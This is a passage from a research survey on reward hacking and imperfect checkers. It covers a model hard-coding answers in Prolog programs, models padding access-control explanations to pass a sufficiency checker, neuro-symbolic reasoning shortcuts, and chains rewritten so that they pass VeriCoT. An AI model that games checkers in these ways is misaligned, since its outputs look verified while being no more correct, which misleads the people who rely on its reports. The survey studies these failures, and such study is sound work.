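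Mellgren and colleagues combined each reward with four prompts. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of 375 problems that the model answered correctly. The second is the percentage of programs they call structurally valid, meaning those with at least one helper fact or rule and at least one arithmetic constraint. The model had up to 20 attempts per problem and stopped at the first one that produced a number, even if the number was wrong.

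| Prompt | Basic reward | With similarity | With similarity and structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 85.3 / 0.3 | 84.5 / 0.3 | 82.9 / 0.0 |
| Numbered steps | 89.9 / 1.6 | 84.5 / 3.2 | 83.7 / 89.6 |
| Every number as a named fact | 66.9 / 94.7 | 73.6 / 92.5 | 62.4 / 90.4 |
| Review before writing code | 88.5 / 1.3 | 88.3 / 0.3 | 87.7 / 91.5 |

The most accurate combination, at 89.9%, almost never produced a structurally valid program. In one example, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the remainder today and a third of what is left tomorrow. The model worked out in prose that 10 cakes would remain, then wrote a program whose only rule was

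`solve(C) :- C = 10.`

Prolog ran this program correctly and returned 10. But an auditor who reads it can't tell where the 10 came from, because all the reasoning is in the prose that Prolog was supposed to replace.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking because they wanted symbolic reasoning but rewarded the right number. That label seems fair for the prompt with numbered steps, which included an instruction to define any necessary intermediate values in Prolog. It is less fair for the minimal template, which included the instruction to write "X = final numeric answer".

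The structure reward largely solved the problem for two of the prompts. Mellgren and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, but the loss of accuracy varied a lot. Accuracy fell by about 6 points with numbered steps and by 0.8 points, or 3 problems out of 375, with the prompt to review the reasoning first. Retries reduced the measured loss. When the model had only one attempt, the structure reward lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 64.3% with numbered steps and from 74.4% to 72.0% with the review prompt.

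Asking the model to write every number as a named fact produced structured programs even with the basic reward, but accuracy was much lower. The model often set up the relations between the facts incorrectly or left a variable without a value. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference programs, with numbered steps and several attempts, reached 65.1% accuracy and 66.1% structural validity, both lower than reinforcement learning with the structure reward.

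Structural validity is a proxy for auditability. A program could state the final answer as a fact, such as `cakes_left(10).`, and have `solve` look it up inside an arithmetic constraint. The program would count as structurally valid and avoid the penalty for stating the final answer, which applies only to numbers written directly in `solve`. But it would be no easier to audit than a program that writes the answer there. Mellgren and colleagues don't report that their model learned to do this, but a stronger model with longer training might.

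### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, have studied a general version of this problem. They mostly work with systems in which a neural network assigns values to named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and fixed logical rules derive a decision from those values. Developers usually train the network with labels for the decisions only, because labelling the concepts is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system makes accurate decisions that comply with the rules but assigns the wrong meanings to the concepts.

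Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car stops whenever it should, so nobody can detect the mistake from its decisions. But if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

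Exclusive-or is the simplest example. The network classifies two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The network could classify every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True digits | Correct output | Digits as read | Output from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

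The network misreads every digit and every output is correct. Collecting more examples won't help, since the table already covers every case.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out how many such readings a task allows. If *n* combinations of concepts lead to the same output, the network can read each of them as any of the *n* without changing that output. This gives *n*^*n* possibilities, and multiplying the results for all the outputs gives the total. For exclusive-or, two combinations lead to 0 and two lead to 1, so there are

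2² × 2² = 16

readings that always give the right output. One is the intended reading and the other 15 are shortcuts. With three digits and a rule that says whether the number of 1s is odd, four combinations lead to each output, and the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. When Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a network on the three-digit task, it learned one of the shortcuts.

In both the trains and the Prolog programs, many outputs earn full reward but only some are what the designers wanted. However, the theory doesn't directly apply to language models, which don't consist of a concept reader and a fixed set of rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues say it is an open question whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They expect that training on large amounts of text and images already teaches a model many ordinary concepts correctly, which would make some shortcuts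 less likely.

### When shortcuts arise

A shortcut, in which a system gets every output right with the wrong concepts, is possible only if the rules give the same output for more than one combination of concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, swapping the two parts of "pedestrian or red light" doesn't change the output. Checking that no two concept values can trade places doesn't rule out shortcuts, because three or more may still be able to trade places in a cycle.

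A shortcut is also possible only if the training examples don't rule it out. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly. More data solves the problem here, though it couldn't for exclusive-or, because addition is a more informative rule.

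Finally, the network must be flexible enough to learn the wrong reading, and training must not penalise it for doing so. Of the 16 readings for exclusive-or, 14 require the network to process both digits together. If the same network has to process each digit separately, only the correct reading and the inverted one remain.

Some systems satisfy a rule without using the concept it was meant to teach. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always denying P, and so never learn Q. This resembles the vacuous theorems in Lean.

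### Ways to rule them out

Changing the rules can remove the ambiguity. If the network reads each digit separately and must predict the sum of two binary digits instead of their exclusive-or, inverting the digits no longer works because 0 + 0 would become 1 + 1. Requiring a second output can also remove the ambiguity. If the network must also predict whether both digits are 1, inverting them gives the wrong answer for 0, 0. Helff and colleagues' isomorphic check is a repair of this general kind. Such repairs aren't always possible. For example, developers can't change the rules of addition to make a network read digits correctly.

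Another option is to require that the network's concepts contain enough information to reconstruct the input. This prevents the network from reading different inputs as the same, and leaves 2! × 2! = 4 of the 16 readings for exclusive-or. The inverted reading is one of them, because inverting the digits again recovers the originals. In Marconato, Teso and Passerini's three-digit experiment, 576 readings remained, and the network again learned a shortcut.

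Labelling the concepts is more reliable. For exclusive-or, combining reconstruction with digit labels for one example of each output leaves only the intended reading. But the number of labels needed generally grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of concepts, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels, in which the network compares new inputs with prototypes, a few labelled examples of each concept. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, this can work as well as full labelling if examples of the same concept form clearly separate clusters. In their comparison of published results, labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on several artificial tasks, but neither did so on the driving task. They list other inexpensive methods, such as encouraging the network to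 use a wider range of concepts, but these offer weaker guarantees or none.

If shortcuts remain, developers can still look for the concepts they affect. One method, called bears, trains several networks to make correct decisions while encouraging them to interpret the concepts differently. If the networks disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, the rules and data probably determine only the meaning of "green light". Developers can then focus their labelling on the other two.

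## Access-control policies: training against checks with known gaps

Most experiments so far have measured a checker's errors with a second checker, a model judge or a small human-labelled sample. Access-control policies, which are rules for allowing or blocking requests, allow exact measurement. If the set of possible requests is finite, a program can work out which facts determined each decision. Experimenters can then remove part of the check, train a model against the rest, and measure the harm.

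### Which facts decided a request

GlassGate is an access-control policy that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests, such as a request to send an email or post data to a website. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses GlassGate and a family of similar policies, which describe each request by ten features: the tool, the access scope, the target domain, the user's role, the user's authorization level, the declared intent, the number of earlier violations, and three yes-or-no features for personal data, financial data and credentials. Their values can combine in 124,416 ways.

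*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) lists GlassGate's nine rules. The first rule that matches a request decides it. Eight rules block requests, and the ninth allows whatever remains. One rule blocks a request if the data include credentials, the target domain is public or unknown, and the tool can send data out. An intern's attempt to email a password to a public website meets all three conditions, so GlassGate blocks it regardless of the user's role.

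A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that every decision has at least one such reason. In GlassGate, 52% of requests have more than one, often because a request breaks several rules. A program can find one by starting with all ten features and going through them in turn, dropping each feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient. It tests sufficiency by trying every combination of values for the features outside the set.

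In the main experiment, the model received a request, the policy's rules and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences explaining the decision for an audit log. A program then matched phrases in the text to find which features it cited. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the text cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share. The exact reward is

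F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

One explanation of a blocked email listed eight features: the intern's role, the lack of authentication, the access scope, the email tool, the personal data, the credentials, the public domain and two earlier violations. Only three of them mattered. The explanation's precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its reward was 0.75 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

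This reward is exact only about which features the text cites. It takes the feature values as given, including someone's earlier decision about what counts as personal data, and it doesn't assess what the text says about the features. Another explanation contradicted itself about whether the policy had allowed the request, but lost reward only for citing irrelevant features.

### Seven incomplete checkers

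The experimenters made seven faulty versions of the exact reward, each with one part changed. Before training, they audited each version on explanations they had constructed for 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, while others cited half of the right features, all ten features, no features, or only irrelevant ones.

The audit's main measure is selection error, the probability that the checker gives a higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Tied scores count as half an error. A perfect checker has a selection error of 0, and random guessing has 0.5. The table gives this error on the policies used for training, followed by the model's average true reward after training. Where the last column has two numbers for one checker, they come from runs with different random seeds.

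| Checker | What it omits or gets wrong | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons and checks the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Randomly misreads whether the text cites a feature | 0.080 | 0.821 |
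| Noise, 15% | Same, more often | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same, more often still | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse vocabulary | Treats related features, such as the three kinds of data, as one | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

On GlassGate itself, the outcome-only checker had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as a coin toss.

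Removing the most influential rule from GlassGate changed 10.1% of all decisions, but the resulting checker had a selection error of only 0.042, meaning it still usually gave the better explanation the higher score. Its error rate on decisions would therefore have been a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

### What the models learned

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, first learned from example explanations. Then, at each of 150 training steps, it wrote eight explanations of one decision and learned from their scores much as in GRPO. Its average true reward on 96 decisions from policies it hadn't trained on was 0.731 before these steps. Training with the exact reward raised this to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

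With the sufficiency checker, the true reward fell to 0.667 in the first run, although the checker's average score on the same test was 0.940. The eight-feature explanation of the blocked email came from this training, and the checker gave it the maximum score. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a model that cites nearly everything is almost sure to pass. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations used fewer words, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding. Recall-only training had a similar result, with a checker score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

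The model nearly always stated the right decision, so the outcome-only checker usually gave all eight explanations the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The model's true reward ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

Random noise did more harm than one might expect from its rate. At 15% noise, the checker had an independent 15% chance of misreading each of the ten features, so the chance of at least one mistake in an explanation was 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. This noise rate is therefore not comparable to reversing 15% of an answer checker's verdicts.

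The coarse vocabulary, the outdated policy and the model judge did little or no harm. Scoring every explanation in a group too low by the same amount doesn't affect training, because the trainer subtracts the group's average. The checker with the outdated policy scored explanations far too low, but it mostly ranked them correctly.

The result for the coarse vocabulary is the most relevant to open concepts. This checker gives full credit to an explanation that cites financial data when the actual reason was the credentials. But citing the credentials earns the same reward, so the model has no incentive to give the wrong reason. This supports the suggestion that training damages a missing concept mainly when the model can gain reward by getting that concept wrong. The support is imperfect because one of the two runs ended 0.065 below the average for the exact reward, which exceeds the 0.05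 limit the experimenters had set for calling a checker harmless.

The model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, had an easier task than most because it only identified the features that an explanation cited, while a program still computed which of them mattered. It caused no measurable harm in its single run, but that result is weak evidence about judges that score quality by a rubric.

Some reward errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a mediocre output can gain so much probability that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Training with a reward that wrongly scores this output as low as the bad ones can reach a good result much sooner than training with the true reward.

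### Limits of the experiment

The sufficiency checker also lowered the true reward in replications, but by less than in the original runs. Originally, training with this checker gave a true reward 0.218 lower than training with the exact reward. In ten comparisons using different training software, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, and seven of these reductions were more than two standard errors above zero. The experimenters tested whether the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision explained the smaller effect, and neither did.

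The model's initial skill made some difference. Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, lost only 0.017 at first, but 0.087 when it had more supervised training before reinforcement learning. A model may need some competence before it can exploit the checker. However, doubling the reinforcement learning from the weaker start still produced no measurable loss. The experiments covered only models of up to 4 billion parameters and one basic training method, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to what would happen in a frontier model.

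When tested on 80 decisions from five real public policies, the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 of 0.779 was nevertheless the highest of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error. F1 is therefore also a proxy, because it weighs missing reasons against irrelevant ones in a fixed way, and an auditor who has to read hundreds of explanations might weigh them differently.

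Arunkumar and colleagues found that the model padded its answers even when every measurement in the reward was exact. In their version of the task, the model doesn't receive the rules. It can test altered requests and check whether a set of features is sufficient, and then it must give a minimal sufficient reason. Their first reward gave 0.25 each for recall and sufficiency, 0.20 for an exactly minimal answer, and 0.15 each for precision and finishing properly, with a small penalty for testing altered requests.

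If three features matter, an answer that cites all three and one irrelevant feature scores about 0.76 before the penalty, while an answer that cites only two of the three scores about 0.47. The reward therefore favors including a feature when its relevance is uncertain. After 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers had fallen from 58% to 33%, while the reward had risen slightly.

Arunkumar and colleagues then gave half of the reward for an exactly minimal answer and deducted points for each surplus feature. One model went from 53% to 56% on new requests, which is within the noise, and a second model, trained the same way from a different start, fell to 6%. The second model's reward fell too, so it had lost the ability to do the task rather than found a loophole, which shows that training can fail even with a well-designed reward.

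### What optimization does to an omitted goal

Padding is one example of a general problem, in which a system sacrifices something its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so they can't all keep increasing forever. A machine maximizes a fixed objective that depends on only some of these attributes.

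A two-attribute version of their example shows the mechanism. A website's owner values advertising revenue *a* and the well-being of its users *b* equally, so the total value is *a* + *b*. Neither can be negative, and limited attention requires *a*² + *b*² to be at most 100. The site starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 8, for a total of 14. A machine that maximises revenue alone moves it through these states:

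| Revenue *a* | Well-being *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The owner benefits briefly and then ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could still reduce that attribute a little to get more of what the objective includes.

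This alone doesn't make the outcome bad. If the site had started with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, maximising revenue would have raised the total from 7 to 10. The stronger theorem requires two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the total below any given level, however low.

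The access-control experiments only partly meet these assumptions. The sufficiency reward encourages the model to trade precision for a better chance of passing. But the theorem assumes an objective that rises whenever one of its attributes does, and the outcome-only reward quickly reaches its maximum without requiring the model to give anything up. The coarse vocabulary creates no trade-off between earning reward and naming the right feature.

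Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. In the second, the person updates the objective as circumstances change, which guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends an update of this second kind, adding a precision term after noticing padding.

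Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the concern to very capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent pursuing a fixed objective defined only by outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. The Phi-3.5-mini result is consistent with this concern, since the more skilled model's explanation score fell more, but the drop was small and is very weak evidence about catastrophes.

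### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when a checker that accepts some wrong answers does net harm. Let *p* be the share of answers the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume the checker accepts every right answer, so the share of all answers that are right is *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers at first, and 30% of those are wrong. Then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all answers are right. If training raises acceptance to 70% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 35% are right. The reward has gone up and the model has got worse. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

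*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*)

The left side is the loss as accepted answers shift from right to wrong, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

Accepted wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share, so the starting mix matters. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were. These percentages aren't general thresholds, because the result also depends on whether learning to give right answers makes the accepted wrong ones more likely too.

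Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. When they also audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were right. They had designed the hint to encourage copying and had trained the model beforehand on examples of copying it, so the experiment shows an extreme case rather than the usual severity of the problem.

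### Can a finite rulebook cover every safe program?

GlassGate's rules settle every possible request. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no rules can do this in a different setting, where an AI agent submits programs and a gatekeeper decides whether to run them. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and run for any length of time. It also assumes that the norm is fixed and concerns only visible behaviour, and that every approval comes with a finite certificate that a machine can check.

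The norm "never open the safe" forbids one particular operation. A program that breaks it is easy to certify as unsafe, because the certificate can be the number of steps the program takes to open the safe. Certifying safety is harder. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs the computation without opening the safe, then opens the safe if the computation finishes. This program is safe only if the computation never finishes. A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe ones could therefore be used to determine which computations never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can do this.

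Some of these programs are short. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is compliant only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Two other norms require that a program not reveal a secret and that it eventually answer every request. For each of these norms, the compliant programs cannot all have certificates, and neither can the violating ones.

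Adding more rules doesn't close the gap. Given any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would make this program unsafe, so the rulebook can't certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. This program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

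The theorem has milder practical consequences than its title suggests. If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for that long, although no method that is always right can be much faster on every program. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status was known. The gatekeeper can also certify only programs of a simple form and reject the rest, as some operating systems do with extensions to their core software, but this means rejecting some safe programs.

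The checker rejects safe programs that it can't certify, so training doesn't reward a model for writing them. This limits coverage, and the model may learn to write simpler programs, which is often what the developers want. By contrast, the sufficiency checker accepts padding, so training makes it more common.

The theorem also doesn't explain why ordinary concepts such as accuracy are open. Its norm is fixed and known, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Pérez-Acle calls the remaining difficulty "computational, not informational". For a newspaper summary, the difficulty is mostly informational. The number of possible summaries below a given length is finite, so a finite table could in principle contain the right verdict on every such summary of a given article. But nobody could fill in the table until people had agreed on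 the borderline cases, which unlimited computing power wouldn't settle.

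## Legal and medical reasoning translated into logic

GlassGate's requests reach the checker already divided into ten features. But questions about benefits law or drug delivery, and a model's reasoning about them, are in ordinary prose, which has to be translated into formulas before a solver can check it. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this translation. Their system, VeriCoT, checks each step of a reasoning chain, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

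### Checking a benefits claim step by step

VeriCoT uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas, including arithmetic, can all be true together. The solver can show that a new formula contradicts the established ones, because they can't all be true together, or that it follows from them, because its negation can't be true together with them.

VeriCoT handles each step as follows:

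1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms if the existing vocabulary isn't sufficient. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT reports the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what is already established. If it does, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. The solver tests whether the established formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes.
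4. Otherwise, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that conflict with the established formulas and repeats the entailment test. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.

A chain passes if every step passes. In Feng and colleagues' main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

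| Step in the reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
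| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the third because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21.

Whether the solver classifies a bad step as contradictory or ungrounded depends on which premises the language model supplies. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the premise about birth years would contradict it. But that premise only sets an upper limit, and "at most 15" is compatible with "at most 18". The solver would find a contradiction only if it also had a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. Without a lower limit, it should classify the step as ungrounded.

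### "Qualifies" and "reasonable care"

The solver has built-in rules for numbers, so "21" and "less than" keep their usual meanings. It has no such rules for "qualifies". The predicate is only a name, and replacing it everywhere with "P7" would leave every verdict unchanged. This does no harm in Charlie's case because the document gives conditions for qualifying, and they come down to an age and an address. (Even the address would need a decision if Charlie spent alternate weeks with Bob.)

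Suppose the document also contained this invented clause: "A parent who took reasonable care to report changes need not repay an overpayment." Charlie moves out, and Bob reports it three weeks late because he was in hospital. The clause is easy to translate:

TookReasonableCare(*x*) → not MustRepay(*x*)

To apply the rule, VeriCoT needs a premise saying that a three-week delay caused by a hospital stay is consistent with reasonable care. The document doesn't contain one, so the language model has to supply it as common sense. The solver will accept this premise if it doesn't conflict with anything already established, but it would accept the opposite premise on the same terms. The language model has therefore decided the legal question, whether Bob took reasonable care, before the solver runs. Adding rules about hospital stays would settle this case but not others, because "reasonable care"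 has open texture.

VeriCoT can also miss exceptions, because it looks for premises that support a step and doesn't search the document for ones that would defeat it. If a later paragraph excluded married children, a chain about a married Charlie could still pass, unless the language model happened to translate that paragraph too.

### Which chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also translated the reasoning into logic. The test sets were ProofWriter, artificial logic puzzles; BioASQ, biomedical questions with research abstracts; and SARA, cases in US tax law. The first three columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated from them. All figures are percentages.

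| Task | Chains that pass | Passing chains with the right answer | All chains with the right answer | Right answers whose chain passes | Wrong answers whose chain passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 56 | 11 |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 26 | 21 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 17 | 10 |

Passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence of a right answer on the puzzles, but hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where chains with wrong answers pass almost as often as chains with right ones. VeriCoT's signal factor *J*, from the discussion of answer checkers, is about 0.45 on the puzzles, 0.05 on the biomedical questions and 0.07 on tax law. The biomedical and tax law tests have only 340 and 367 questions, so neither of their values is clearly different from zero.

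These values would not fairly measure VeriCoT's own errors, because VeriCoT is meant to judge the reasoning rather than the answer. Ungrounded steps are the most common failure, and Feng and colleagues take this to mean that models often make unsupported assumptions. The low pass rates therefore reflect some mixture of bad reasoning and the limits of the translation. Separating the two would require people to label the reasoning itself.

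Nearly all the passes depended on premises the language model supplied. Without premise generation, pass rates fell to 3.3% on the puzzles, 2.9% on the biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax law.

### Repairing a failed chain

VeriCoT can return its error reports to the model, which then rewrites its reasoning. One round raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy changed little, falling 1.7 points on the puzzles and rising 0.6 on the biomedical questions and 1.4 on tax law. Feng and colleagues print three of the repairs in full, and their quality varies a lot.

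In a puzzle about animals, the model's conclusion that the mouse visits the rabbit was correct, but its reasoning included the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and no other animal eats anything. But in the puzzle, the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT flagged the claim as ungrounded, and the model removed it, which improved the reasoning.

The tax case concerned farm work for an American employer. The model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT marked the step as untranslatable because its formal language can't express possibility. The model then deleted the remark. Its answer was right and didn't need the caveat, but a lawyer would sometimes want one, and under this check including one can only hurt the model's chance of passing.

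The biomedical question was whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of channel in cell membranes, can deliver drugs, and the expected answer was yes. The model's first chain of reasoning included the claim that large therapeutic molecules can pass through these channels. But under VeriCoT's premises, the limit is 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and all large therapeutic molecules are heavier. The solver found the contradiction, the model rewrote its reasoning, and the new version passed the check.

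The published formulas for the new version still contain the conflict. In them, one type of connexin hemichannel admits every large molecule, no connexin hemichannel admits anything over 1,000 daltons, and every large molecule is over 1,000 daltons. A channel of this type also exists. These formulas can all be true only if there are no large molecules, and the solver accepts them because the new version has no formula stating that large molecules exist. The first version failed because it included that statement, which the rewriting removed. The result resembles a vacuous theorem in Lean.

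### Training a model to pass

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed both VeriCoT and a model judge's review of their premises. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. Each pair contained two chains for the same question, a preferred one that had passed VeriCoT and a rejected one that had failed. The first stage used about 1,200 examples and the second used 900 pairs.

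In each cell, the first number is the percentage of chains that passed and the second is the percentage of right answers.

| Training | Biomedical questions | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 / 77.4 | 21.8 / 47.5 |
| Supervised, randomly chosen chains | 22.9 / 78.5 | 24.6 / 47.3 |
| Supervised, chains that passed | 22.9 / 79.7 | 23.2 / 51.1 |
| Supervised on chains that passed, then DPO | 26.8 / 79.4 | 27.8 / 51.8 |

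In the first stage, choosing chains that had passed instead of random ones improved accuracy by 1.2 points on the biomedical questions and 3.8 on the puzzles, but did not make the model's own chains more likely to pass. Accuracy probably improved because chains that pass contain more right answers and so make better examples. The second stage, preference training, raised the pass rate by about 4 points on both tasks but barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.3 points on the biomedical questions (one question out of 340) and rose by 0.7 on the puzzles (about three out of 400).

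The model can learn to write reasoning that passes VeriCoT's check without getting more answers right. The biomedical result is unsurprising if right and wrong answers pass at similar rates, because then the preferred chain in a pair differs from the rejected one mainly in how easily VeriCoT can verify it. After preference training, about nine more biomedical chains passed with right answers and about four more with wrong ones. These numbers show no sign of serious harm. Reasoning that passes is also useful in itself because it comes with a list of the premises a reader would have to accept.

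The conference version, by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), adds a trial of reinforcement learning. Adding VeriCoT's verdict to a reward for right answers raised the biomedical pass rate from 25.6% to 27.4% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, but the share of passing chains that reached the right answer fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The puzzles showed the same pattern. The training lasted only four steps, too few to tell whether the model would have learned to exploit the check.

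### What the solver takes on trust

VeriCoT can prove that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, it can't guarantee that the translation is faithful or that the premises are true. They use a model judge to check the premises. In tax law, the judge rated 93.5% of the premises taken from the text as supported by that text and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable, but these ratings are no more certain than any other model's opinion.

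Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, describe the "semantic-gap regime". If the formal language can't express the relevant meaning, or the translation departs from the source, a solver may make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

In one of Ramírez and Alvarez's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model had to put objects in order from clues such as which one was leftmost. It got 31.7% of 120 puzzles right by answering directly, and 27.5% when it translated the clues for a solver. The solver returned an order for about 61% of the puzzles, so more than half of its orders were wrong, even though each one satisfied the constraints the solver had received. They then added a program that compared each constraint with the sentence it came from and corrected simple mistakes, such as swapping "before" and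 "after". Accuracy rose to 93.3% with the same model and solver.

The repair worked because "before" has a fixed meaning that a program can look for in a sentence. A program has no comparable way to decide whether a sentence about a hospital stay describes reasonable care.

### Comparing independent translations

If one translation can't be trusted, one can make several and look for disagreements. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) does this with two Texas legal codes. It translates the logic back into English, as some Lean projects do, but a model then translates that English into logic again so that a formal tool can compare the two formulas. Clark and Katz (2026) object in *FOL-Proof* that a systematic mistake can survive this round trip too.

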